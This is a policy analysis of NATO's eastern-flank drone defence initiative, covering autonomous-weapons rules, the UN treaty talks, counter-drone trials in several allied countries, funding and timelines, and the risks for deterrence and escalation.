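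Most autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. An automatic counter-drone gun at an American base in Poland could qualify. A drone that searched the uncrewed zone for vehicles and attacked them by itself would need the review.

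A Pentagon official, citing the directive, told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive requires less than that, unless "in the loop" includes people who only supervise.

The American rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or harm civilians in host countries. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily built weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons in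 their territory. Congress may set limits too. A Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Hegseth has since increased the pressure to approve counter-drone weapons quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a memo dated 5 November requires officials to record as a "risk of inaction" any delay or refusal of a request to use these weapons. Legal reviews continue, but they now reach the Pentagon's top lawyers through the legal adviser of the task force that promotes the weapons. Officials may therefore have to justify a well-founded delay more than a hasty approval.

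All of this binds only American forces, but Rosenberg expects mostly European units to run the uncrewed zone. Those units would follow national rules, which use different terms. The United Kingdom, for example, requires "appropriate human oversight". The EU's AI Act won't make these rules uniform, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same camera software to police or border guards, the act would cover that use, so parts of the sensor network could fall under it even though the weapons would not.

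### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its decisions require consensus, so any party can block one. Its review conference in Geneva was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). The conference ran into the early hours of the 21st and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

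The parties instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide later whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Belgium and the United States, both NATO members, are therefore on opposite sides.

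*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker. Early in the week, most governments backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on reports from closed meetings, but the outcome he reports matches JURIST's account. His details of the last hours mainly concern Russia, so they give less support to the headline's claim that the United States also blocked the rules.

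The number of states that support a treaty depends on how support is defined. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98, while JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called its result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result, and Stop Killer Robots warned in its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* that delay puts civilians at risk.

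### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters of a treaty argue that the law of armed conflict depends on human judgement. Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, and two colleagues write that telling soldiers from civilians and weighing civilian harm both require it. They want people to make the key decisions before, during and after an attack. They also want machines to be predictable and their actions explainable, but they consider explainability difficult because AI often works in ways that even experts don't understand. They think it would be difficult to give a European drone wall a high degree of autonomy while keeping meaningful human control. A treaty would also make promises like NATO's more durable. A government can now loosen its policy with a memorandum, and Washington has ordered a rewrite of its own policy.

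Opponents reply that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. They also point out that governments still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A broad ban could outlaw the automatic guns that have protected ships for decades, and might leave defenders too slow against a swarm. Lee and colleagues concede part of this, since they think NATO would need to match an enemy swarm's autonomy to stop it.

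Russia is the hardest problem for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. It already uses the V2U, a drone that apparently chooses its own targets, and it could refuse to sign. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, largely because Russia never joined it. They would probably be reluctant to accept another restriction that Russia ignored. Supporters could negotiate outside the UN convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the resulting treaty would not bind Russia either.

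A narrower treaty would meet several of these objections. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and limiting the rest to certain targets, places and times. Such rules could still allow interceptors that chase Shaheds, but would ban drones that hunt infantry on their own. The most contested case for the EFDI would be drones that attack tanks without human approval, because a tank is an object with people inside.

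Checking compliance would still be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by a single software setting. NATO could show inspectors its approval logs to support its promise, but it could not make Russia do the same.

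## Trials, purchases and timetable

The allies plan to have a first counter-drone version of the EFDI ready in 2027. Between September 2025 and October 2026 they tested parts of it in Lithuania, Finland, Romania and Latvia. Public accounts of these trials give far more detail about their size than about how often the equipment worked. Spending is also hard to trace, because member countries buy most of the equipment themselves and NATO's announcement of its largest counter-drone spending pledge does not mention the initiative.

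### The first trials, from Lithuania to Romania

LANDCOM tests equipment for the initiative under its Task Force X programme, in which soldiers use new technology during exercises. In the first trial, in Lithuania in September 2025, German forces worked with ground robots and counter-drone equipment. The second, at Riihimäki in southern Finland that December, focused on connectivity. Brig. Chris Gent described both trials to C4ISRNET but gave no results or numbers of troops or machines. Figures from Finland would be especially useful because cold drains batteries and forests weaken radio links.

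Much more is public about a trial in April 2026 at Capu Midia, a firing range on Romania's Black Sea coast. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026), it involved about 500 people from 21 allied countries. Half came from Romania's armed forces and defence agencies, and half from companies. They set up roughly 215 systems across a 2.5-kilometre area, including radars, microphones, radio detectors, jammers and weapons.

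Their task was to make these systems work as a single defence. Target drones flew over the sea in patterns that imitated a swarm, and Ukrainian experts helped keep the tactics realistic. NATO Allied Command Transformation mentions successful interception but does not give the number of target drones or the share that the systems detected or stopped. It describes the event as a baseline for later experiments, but outsiders can't measure progress against it without those figures.

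The range was also far more crowded than a border would be, because the trial was meant to try many products together. It had 86 systems per kilometre, a density that would require about 300,000 systems on a 3,500-kilometre border. The trial therefore can't show how well a sparse line of sensors would work, where a drone might pass just one microphone and one radar. In one respect, conditions were probably harder than on a border, since jammers and radio detectors can interfere with each other at close quarters.

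The Romanian trial was part of LCI-X, the counter-drone programme that Allied Command Transformation runs separately from the EFDI. LANDCOM will benefit from it only if the two commands share their results and use compatible connections.

### Exercises and interceptors in Latvia, May 2026

On 27 April 2026 the US Army began Sword 26, a series of exercises planned for eight countries in the far north, the Baltic region and Poland. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Sword* (2026) describes the main aim as putting the EFDI into practice. The article appeared on the opening day, so it is evidence only of what the army intended.

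In May, Latvia's Mechanized Infantry Brigade tested ground robots during the exercise Crystal Arrow, and the organisers linked sensors and weapons within Latvia. Maj. Eduards Šinkūns, the brigade's head of planning and training, told reporters that Latvian troops train every day to secure the "kill zone" with uncrewed systems alone. He declined to say how Latvia would defend itself against an invasion. C4ISRNET disclosed that NATO had paid for the travel and accommodation of visiting journalists, including its own. The outlet still reported that allies differ over permission to fire, but its reporter presumably saw mostly what NATO chose to show.

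The most informative results came from a showcase for start-ups on 26 May at Sēlija, a training area in central Latvia. *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports both hits and misses. An interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser missed its target, but a later attempt succeeded. Nordic Air Defence's Kreuger 100 hit its target, missed and then hit again. Blaze, made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, also brought down its target. It finds and follows a drone by itself, but an operator decides whether to set off the warhead.

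That makes four hits in six attempts. With so few attempts, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Light rain over the range reduced visibility, but nobody was jamming the interceptors as an enemy would.

If the true success rate is two in three and each attempt is independent, sending up to three interceptors at every drone would stop about 96% of them. A raid by 20 drones could still use up 60 interceptors and would have a 53% chance of getting at least one drone through. Maj. Modris Kairišs, who heads Latvia's centre for autonomous systems, said at the range that the defenders have to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

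Misses also raise the cost. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, advised investors to look for defences that cost less than $30,000 per engagement against Shahed-type drones. Two Merops interceptors at $15,000 each would reach that limit. Latvia is still sending mobile teams with Blaze and Eraser interceptors to its eastern border, which makes sense because it has had trouble stopping drones at all.

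### The October trials in Latvia

Allied Command Transformation returned to Latvia in October for two weeks of experiments at Sēlija and the Ādaži military base. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026) reports that nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries took part. This series of experiments had almost three times as many partners as earlier ones.

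The trials had three parts. DiBaX tested the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Telecompaper's *Cetin contributes to open RAN project at Nato Dibax* (2026) reports that 22 allied countries and more than 60 industry partners took part. The Czech network operator Cetin and its partners brought mobile 5G equipment and passive radar. A hydrogen-powered airship from the company Kelluu watched the ground and relayed data. Next-Generation Targeting combined data from several countries into one picture and offered commanders options. LCI-X again tested sensors and weapons against drones.

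The trials ended with a three-day event, NATO FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects). According to Shephard's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario in the face of eastern*, the aim was to see how weapons and other systems could fit into the EFDI. The October series is therefore more clearly linked to the initiative than the Romanian trial was. The scenario included a swarm of drones and a ground robot that evacuated a casualty.

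Adm. Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, told reporters, "It's not a show." According to *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026), he said NATO wanted companies to discover early which problems they had to solve. He also welcomed the presence of venture capitalists, who could finance promising companies on the spot. These aims conflict because companies have good reason to hide failures from possible investors. NATO could reduce the problem by publishing hit and detection rates for each type of system without naming the manufacturers.

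Cazalet's photograph of one of the interceptors, taken through a thermal camera, shows a target built to resemble a Shahed in a long glide after an interceptor had hit it. If a damaged drone glides five metres forward for every metre it falls, one hit at a height of 500 metres lands 2.5 kilometres away, while one that simply drops would land within about 500 metres. Maps of safe places to shoot would therefore need much wider margins for drones with wings.

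### Firing across a border

By the end of 2026, NATO hoped to test whether a sensor in one country could guide a weapon in another. In May, Gent told Rozouvan that he wanted "a challenging scenario", since drones do not follow national boundaries. None of the trials described above required this kind of cross-border guidance. The October trials involved many countries but took place on two bases in Latvia.

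It is unclear whether the cross-border test has taken place. The Latvian ministry's announcement of the October trials does not mention it, and neither does Teige's report on the LandEuro conference in Wiesbaden in early December. Both are short and predate the deadline, so the omission proves little. At the conference, Maj. Gen. Christopher Norrie presented the goal as "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank", according to Adamowski (2026), in *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*.

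If Lithuania and Poland tested the connection with one target drone, at a time and under rules agreed beforehand, a hit would show that it works, but not that officers could intercept an unexpected drone in the middle of the night. A more convincing test would include several unannounced drones, one of them friendly, and some jamming. The organisers would publish the time from detection to interception and the number of targets missed.

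TechRadar bases its claim that combat has already proved the model on the downing of one Iranian Shahed in Kuwait. Kuwait is not in NATO, and the multinational data backbone was still in development in May 2026. TechRadar may have meant that American forces used similar equipment or a similar way of connecting it, since the US Army sent Merops to the Middle East during the war with Iran. The interception would count as a test of the EFDI's model only if a track from one unit's sensor guided another unit's weapon. Unless an official account identifies the sensor, the network and the interceptor, the claim is weak evidence that the model works.

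### Who pays for the equipment

NATO has no single budget for the EFDI. Member countries pay for most of the sensors, drones and weapons, and choose which of them to connect. Lt. Col. Steffen Bott managed an industry day held by NATO's air command in Germany in mid-2026. He said there that neither the military nor NATO signs contracts with defence companies (Urbancik, *NATO's drone problem*). He was presumably describing the air command's role, because NATO's agencies do sign contracts. One bought the alliance's version of Maven. In July, NATO (2026) announced that another had awarded a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars for surveillance drones.

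The US Army and LANDCOM also use prize challenges to find products. Sawser's slides outline a process in which the military sets a requirement, companies compete to meet it, and testing comes before larger-scale production. Gen. Christopher Donahue's command had favoured this sequence from the beginning. A prize can bring in a small company that could not last through a long tender, but the winner still needs a government to buy its product in quantity.

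The largest sum comes from Drone Edge, an initiative the allies announced on 7 July 2026 at a defence industry forum during NATO's summit in Ankara. They promised to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years and to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. Some of the training will take place through an existing scheme for aircrew, which grew to 20 members when Finland, France and Sweden joined at the forum.

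Neither of NATO's two July texts on Drone Edge mentions the EFDI, so they do not show how much of the $40 billion will go to it. The pledge covers the whole alliance, so a system that protects an airport in Portugal would presumably count as much as one on the Estonian border. The texts also do not specify how much of the money governments had already planned to spend.

The border in the earlier example, with 350 launch sites, would need 14,000 interceptors. At the Merops price of $15,000 each, they would cost $210 million, or about half of one per cent of the pledge. Most of the spending would go on radars, missiles, vehicles, networks and people.

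The training goal is harder to judge, because the announcement gives no starting number. Five times as many operators would be 10,000 if the allies started with 2,000, but 100,000 if they started with 20,000. Keeping two people on duty around the clock at each of the 350 launch sites would take about 2,900 people working 40-hour weeks. The allies might already have that many drone operators between them, but many would belong to other units or serve in countries far from the border.

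### Two marketplaces

On 5 November NATO (2026) launched a marketplace for counter-drone technology as part of Drone Edge. According to the July announcement, the marketplace was to offer systems that NATO had tested and found compatible with its own. The US Army has run a similar marketplace for longer. A Pentagon task force manages it and offers allies radars, jammers, interceptors and simple physical barriers, according to the U.S. Army (2026).

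Both marketplaces could shorten the search for suitable equipment. In a traditional purchase, each country writes its own requirements and runs its own tests, which can take years. The American marketplace also combines the allies' orders. Suppose a company has to spend $5 million on tools before it can make a new interceptor. That cost adds $25,000 to the price of each interceptor if one country orders 200, but $5,000 if five countries order 200 each.

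Every product in the American marketplace must meet data standards that the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on in March 2026, which should make the products easier to connect to a shared network. The U.S. Army also links its marketplace to the EFDI, writing that recent exercises showed that the initiative needs such systems. It does not give a funding figure for the initiative.

The army wanted 25 countries to have access by the end of summer 2026. It had earlier agreements with five, including Poland and Romania, and nine allies attended the signing in Paris in June. Poland was in both groups, so the total was at most 13, and the army had about three months to find at least 12 more. Access does not oblige a country to buy anything, so the value of orders would be a better measure of success.

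### The target for 2027

On 3 December 2026 Brig. Gen. François d'Eimar de Jabrun of Allied Land Command told the LandEuro conference that the aim was a first counter-drone capability in 2027. *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that eight countries will form the first group but names only Latvia. Sword 26 also took place in eight countries, but nothing shows that they are the same eight. De Jabrun said the developers had completed a milestone for the common platform, but he gave no date for individual sites in Latvia.

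Adamowski calls the target an "initial operational capability", meaning a first, limited version that is ready for use. It is less clear what this version will include. Teige emphasises detection, with the countries sharing warnings and the same picture of the sky, but counter-drone operations normally also include jamming drones or shooting them down. LANDCOM could therefore claim to have met the target by connecting eight countries' screens, even if each country could still fire only on what its own sensors had found.

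The date is also vague, since "2027" could mean January or December. A useful definition of success would specify how much of each border the sensors cover, what share of small drones they detect, how quickly warnings reach neighbouring countries and how many interceptors are ready. Without such criteria, officials can decide afterwards whether the plan succeeded.

The target is much more modest than the headlines of August 2026 suggested. It covers counter-drone work in part of the flank and does not include a finished uncrewed zone, thousands of attack drones or most of the 50 capabilities planners want. Starting with counter-drone work is sensible because drones already cross the border in peacetime and the countries can learn from each incident. Progress there will be weaker evidence of whether the allies could stop an armoured force.

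### The EU's separate projects

The European Union has its own plans for the same border. In September 2025, after Russian drones entered Poland, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, called a "drone wall" an "immediate priority". The wall would detect, track and intercept drones, and form the core of a broader project, Eastern Flank Watch. That project also covers ground fortifications, security in the Baltic and Black Seas and surveillance from space, according to *EU vows haste in ‘drone wall’ plan for eastern borders* (Höller, 2025). The European Commission's Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030, published in October 2025, set a deadline of the end of 2027 for a drone defence initiative, the successor to the drone wall, and the end of 2028 for Eastern Flank Watch.

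The Baltic states had proposed a drone wall before the incursion, and the EU had turned down a request to fund it earlier in 2025. In June 2026 the EU's eastern members were still asking for the initiative to begin and for European money for a common anti-drone system, according to Libertad Digital's *Los países del flanco Este de la UE piden activar la iniciativa* (2026). EUalive's *Baltic states seek EU funds for counter-drone capabilities* reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have also jointly asked the European Commission for additional funds. The project may well miss its deadline, since it was an immediate priority in September but still needed activating the following June.

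| Due | Goal | Who has to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | First cross-border test from sensor to weapon | LANDCOM and at least two members |
| Mid-2027 | Lithuania's integrated anti-drone system | Lithuania |
| During 2027 | First counter-drone capability in eight countries | LANDCOM and the eight countries |
| End of 2027 | Five times as many drone operators | NATO members |
| End of 2027 | Drone defence initiative, successor to the drone wall | The EU and its members |
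| End of 2028 | Eastern Flank Watch | The EU and its members |
| Mid-2031 | More than $40 billion invested in counter-drone systems | NATO members |

If LANDCOM declares its first capability early in 2027, Lithuania's own system may be unfinished and many of the new operators will still be in training. A declaration late in the year would be more believable but leave little room for delays.

### What could delay the system

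Production may be the biggest obstacle. A representative of Alta Ares, a French maker of interceptors, told Urbancik that there was "not enough on offer" to meet future demand. Companies have a reason to call their products scarce, but other evidence supports the claim. Germany's brigade in Lithuania expects its first Skyranger 30 air-defence vehicles with counter-drone missiles between 2027 and 2028. Each vehicle carries nine missiles, so a battery of six can fire 54 before reloading. Russia sent more than 400 drones at Ukraine on one night in November 2026. The Skyranger's cannon can shoot down some smaller drones, but a battery would still need cheaper interceptors as well.

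Ukraine's wartime industry made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the country's security council, or about 274 a day. At that rate, it could fill the 14,000 places in the earlier border example in less than two months. NATO countries could buy from Ukrainian companies or build their designs under licence. But the air command restricted its industry day to companies from NATO members, which excluded some of the most experienced manufacturers.

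More interceptors would not help if crews could not find their targets. Senior Lt. Oleksandr Vorobiov, a deputy air-defence chief in a Ukrainian army corps, told Urbancik that radars can lose a small drone for ten seconds. A pilot then has to take over if the interceptor's camera has not yet found the target. Vorobiov said reliable detection is the biggest gap, and that the lack of it is why Ukraine has no fully autonomous interceptors. Lithuania may have to wait up to two years for new radars, so some border sites could have interceptors before they have tracks good enough to guide them.

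The overlapping schemes could cause further delay. A start-up may have to show that its product fits NATO's marketplace, the US Army's data standards, an EU project and individual governments' requirements. A large company can assign staff to each application, but a firm with 20 employees may have to choose which to pursue. Origin Robotics has sought work under both national and EU schemes. Latvia has chosen its interceptor for the border, and the company had already formed a partnership in 2025 to compete for work on the EU's drone wall.

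Some overlap between schemes is useful. A country can buy through the American marketplace if NATO's is slow, and competition may keep prices down. The EU can also pay for surveillance by border guards that falls outside a military project. But overlap causes problems when two schemes use different data formats or buy duplicate sensors for the same stretch of border. The European Defence Fund supports the Thales-led project that Ruitenberg described, which runs alongside the EFDI. A joint test of the two networks would show whether Europe is building one system or several. NATO and the EU could also require each scheme to accept any product that passes the other's connection test.

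The initiative depends on American staff as well as American software. Donahue left after 18 months in command, according to the U.S. Army's *USAREUR-AF Commander Relinquishes Command*, and by December Norrie was acting commander. Work on the 2027 target has continued, which suggests the initiative does not depend on one general. The American engineers who built the data backbone would be much harder to replace if Washington reassigned them during the first year of operation. The eight countries could prepare by having their own engineers run the network for several weeks in 2027 while the Americans only watch.

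## Whether the system would deter an attack or make one more likely

Supporters of the EFDI argue that it would persuade Russia that a quick seizure of allied land would fail. Critics of fast, partly automated weapons near a border fear that such weapons could turn a mistake into a battle, or convince Moscow that NATO is preparing to attack. Both arguments depend on the system being fast and close to the border, so NATO can't gain the benefit without accepting some of the risk.

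### How the system is meant to deter

Sensors would make it harder for Russia to surprise NATO. Brig. Gen. Jamie Murray, the deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told C4ISRNET that the initiative gives an attacker a "day zero problem", because NATO could detect and strike the attackers immediately. Machines in the uncrewed zone would take the first losses, which would give commanders time to move their brigades and governments time to consult. If Russian troops were still fighting in the border strip three days into an attack, Moscow would have no fait accompli to defend.

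NATO used to rely more on what Murray called a tripwire force, a small number of soldiers whose deaths would bring the rest of the alliance into the war. He said NATO's logic had moved to "deterrence by punishment and denial".

Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg, the initiative's lead planner, told Manea that Russia prefers to wage war through something close to a fait accompli, citing Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014 and the opening phase of the 2022 invasion. He sees a quick seizure and a war of attrition largely as successive stages rather than alternatives. In 2022, Ukraine stopped the quick seizure but years of attrition followed, which is an uncomfortable precedent for NATO. Struwe (2026), in the Danish commentary *Lars Struwes ugeanalyse*, makes the same point about NATO's plans, arguing that stopping an offensive does not necessarily end the war.

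### The calculation behind deterrence

The planners hope to deter Russia by lowering the chance that an attack succeeds. Call that chance p, and let V be the value of success to Russia and L its loss from failure. Russia can expect to gain from an attack when pV is greater than (1 − p)L. If V and L are both 10 and p is 0.6, Russia's expected net gain is 6 − 4 = 2. If the EFDI lowers p to 0.4, Russia can expect a net loss of 2.

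Raising C, the cost of failure, can have the same effect. With p still at 0.6, doubling C to 20 also turns the gain of 2 into a loss of 2. Adm. Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, seemed to have this in mind in The Kyiv Independent's *We're ready to make any Russian move cost far more*.

The formula leaves out several things, starting with misjudgement. Deterrence depends on Putin's estimate of p, and in 2022 he apparently expected Kyiv to fall within days. If p is really 0.4 but his generals tell him it is 0.6, he attacks. A secret system can't correct this error, so NATO has a reason to publicise what the EFDI can do, although publicity also helps Russia prepare against it.

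Leaders also have domestic motives. If Putin expected a loss of 3 from doing nothing, perhaps because he would look weak at home, he would prefer an attack with an expected loss of 2.

The formula also assumes that NATO fights. nra.lv's *NATO Eiropas spēku virspavēlnieks definē “uzvaras teoriju* (2026) describes a common fear in Latvia that the alliance would spend its time "coordinating a response" and then decide that a town like Narva wasn't worth a third world war. If NATO backs down, Russia gains the full 10. If NATO fights and p is 0.4, Russia expects to lose 2. Russia therefore breaks even if the chance that NATO backs down is one in six, and expects to gain 4 if it is one in two. Better drones would do little to deter Moscow if it doubted that anyone would order them to fire. The EFDI may reduce this doubt somewhat, since many of the weapons would belong to the border states, which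 have the most reason to fire at once.

### How Russia could adapt

Russia would choose where to attack, whereas NATO has to defend the whole border. In the earlier example, 350 launch sites hold 14,000 interceptors, but an attack on a 30-kilometre stretch would face only about three sites with 120 interceptors, enough for 60 targets at two interceptors each. Even if neighbouring sites doubled the number of interceptors, 120 drones would use them all up, and Russia has sent more than 400 at Ukraine in one night.

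Many of those drones could be decoys. If a decoy costs $2,000, 60 of them cost $120,000, while 120 Merops interceptors cost $1.8 million. NATO would need mobile reserves and nearby depots, along with guns and jammers for the cheapest drones.

Jamming would also be heavy. Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said in a speech reported by DefenseScoop that "we're going to have an EW-dense, unmanned-dense environment", where EW stands for electronic warfare. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that winning a war between AI-enabled forces requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio frequencies that sensors and data links use. A Russian column on an open road could cross a 15-kilometre zone in half an hour, so Russia might need only a short period of effective jamming on a foggy morning.

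Struwe warns that NATO may overrate its technology and underrate its opponent's ability to learn. The war in Ukraine supports the second point. When drones made it too dangerous to advance in columns, Russian troops began infiltrating in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles, often in bad weather. Maj. Eduards Šinkūns of Latvia's Mechanized Infantry Brigade told C4ISRNET that vehicles no longer move in the zone between the armies because "any movement is destroyed". That is often true, but Russia has still captured towns, slowly and with enormous losses. This is good evidence that drones can prevent a quick victory, but not that they can stop a determined army for good.

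Attacks below the threshold of war are harder to deter. Murray's most demanding case was "a gambling Putin" who sends in a few forces, "nibbling" at a member country, and bets that NATO won't react. If Russia sent 50 armed men without insignia, it could deny involvement and might lose only 2 if they failed. An attack with a 40% chance of success would then have an expected gain of 2.8, and NATO would have to push that chance below about 17% to make the expected gain negative. Cameras could make a denial less believable by showing where the men came from. But an officer would be reluctant to send an attack drone at people who looked like local residents, and the system could do nothing about arson or a cyberattack on a power company.

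### Whether drones can hold ground

Drones can make land too dangerous for an enemy to use, but they can't search a building or govern a town. If Russian troops crossed the river into Narva and occupied apartment blocks in the first hour, drones might stop supplies from reaching them, but soldiers would have to clear the buildings.

The planners accept this, and their statement, reproduced by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, leaves that job to soldiers. Maj. Matt Blubaugh, the spokesperson for US Army Europe and Africa, said the initiative "does not replace tanks, artillery, fighter aircraft, or soldiers", according to The Next Web. It is supposed to preserve their combat power and give commanders more time. This is a good reply to the objection that robots can't defend a country alone, but it also means deterrence still depends on whether enough brigades can arrive before the machines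 run out.

The statement mentions war games that exposed weaknesses in NATO's forces but gives no results, so outsiders have to rely on other games. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), David Shlapak and Michael Johnson of RAND, an American research organisation, reported a series in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. They estimated that about seven brigades, three heavily armoured, could prevent this with support from aircraft and artillery. Since then, NATO has sent more troops to the region and admitted Finland and Sweden, while Russia has lost much of the army it had. But if an attack moved as fast as in those games, machines that delayed it by two days would give NATO almost twice as long to respond.

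A more recent exercise suggests that such a delay is possible. During Hedgehog, held in Estonia in May 2025, about ten Ukrainian drone specialists played the enemy against an attacking NATO force of several thousand. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that they notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes in about half a day. Similar teams could presumably do the same to a Russian column. However, the NATO attackers had taken few precautions against drones, and Russian troops with years of experience in Ukraine would take more.

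In December 2025 the German newspaper Welt and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg ran a wargame that tested political will. In the game, Russia claimed there was a humanitarian crisis in Kaliningrad as a pretext to seize the Lithuanian city of Marijampolė with about 15,000 troops. The players representing the United States declined to invoke NATO's mutual defence clause, Germany hesitated, and Russia largely got what it wanted. The players' choices in one game can't predict what governments would do, but they show how an attack could succeed without defeating NATO's weapons, which fits the one-in-six result above.

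### How a mistake could escalate

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the warning, but that was enough time for him to question it. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warning.

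Most false alarms on the eastern flank would kill nobody, because the interceptor would be chasing a bird or a stray drone. A mistake involving a crewed aircraft would be far more dangerous. Suppose a border post mistakes a Russian helicopter for a drone and shoots it down. A Russian battery fires at the launcher, and NATO's software marks the battery as a target. If each step takes three to five minutes, the planners' figure, both sides could have fired twice before their defence ministers had spoken to anyone. Requiring a human decision on each shot would slow this down, but NATO has not made clear whether its promise to do so covers interceptors.

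Two automated systems could also escalate by reacting to each other. Suppose NATO's software detects ten Russian drones near the border and launches 20% more than it detects, and Russia's software responds in the same way. After ten such steps, each taking 30 seconds, one side has 62 drones in the air. If each side instead launches 20% fewer than it detects, the number falls to about one. Neither side would know the other's rule, and a rule that looked cautious in an exercise might lead to escalation when paired with Russia's. Russia is building its own defences against drones. The state outlet Vesti.ru reported that its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a layered system in June 2026, although Ukraine's drones were presumably the main reason.

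Financial markets had an accident of this kind on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in one futures market stopped the fall there, and prices began to recover. Pauses could help on a border too. For example, a rule could forbid software to return fire across the frontier without a new order from a person. But pauses would take away some of the speed that the EFDI is meant to provide.

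Research on military AI partly supports these worries. Kunertova concludes that AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation, though it does not create new kinds of vulnerability. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described a war game about a crisis in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. They also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which is a serious problem for the idea of letting machines absorb the first attack. An attack that destroys 100 robots puts less pressure on NATO to escalate than one that kills 100 soldiers, which makes an accident easier to contain but may also make Russia more willing to attack.

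### Defence that can look like preparation for attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a country's efforts to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming. He considered the danger greatest when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and striking first brings an advantage.

Much of the EFDI would look defensive even to a suspicious neighbour. Its microphones only gather information, and its short-range interceptors are of little use against a city. Other parts are ambiguous. Estonia's rocket artillery, which has a 290-kilometre range, could stop Russian reinforcements, but it could also reach St Petersburg, about 135 kilometres from Narva. NATO also wants to use the EFDI to practise breaking through similar Russian defences. It would need those skills to restore allied territory, but a Russian planner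 would notice that they could also be used to take Russian territory.

Either side could also gain by striking first. Suppose each keeps 1,000 drones in forward depots, and a surprise attack would destroy half of the other side's. In a crisis, each would know that waiting might leave it with 500. NATO can reduce the pressure to strike first by dispersing and hiding its drones, so that a surprise attack would destroy only a few.

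Some of the language about the initiative makes it sound more aggressive. The leaked papers' slogan, "See first. Decide first. Strike first.", could mean striking first in a battle that has already begun, or hitting Russia before it attacks. The Next Web encouraged the second reading by writing that the goal was to hit an attack "before it moves". The published concept statement is milder. It says the advantage goes to the force that can "see first, strike farther, and decide faster", but doesn't promise to strike first. Neither version is a rule on when NATO may open fire.

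The provision on the uncrewed zone is more significant, because it concerns what NATO might do before a war. The zone "can be expanded to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change". Some of the lines that NATO intends to hold may be well inside allied territory, so an expansion could mean moving machines up to the border. This is the more likely reading, since putting weapons on Russian soil in peacetime would be an invasion, but the text doesn't rule out a deployment across the border. Even a lawful expansion could look threatening to Russian officers, who would see thousands of armed drones arrive during a crisis and have to guess whether they would stop at the border.

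Murray told C4ISRNET that NATO reserves the right to hit military targets "if deterrence has failed", and then said the kill zone could lie on Russia's side of the border. He was therefore describing a response to an attack, and international law allows a country to strike an attacker's forces on the attacker's own territory. Quoted without that condition, the second remark sounds like a plan to occupy or bombard a strip of Russia.

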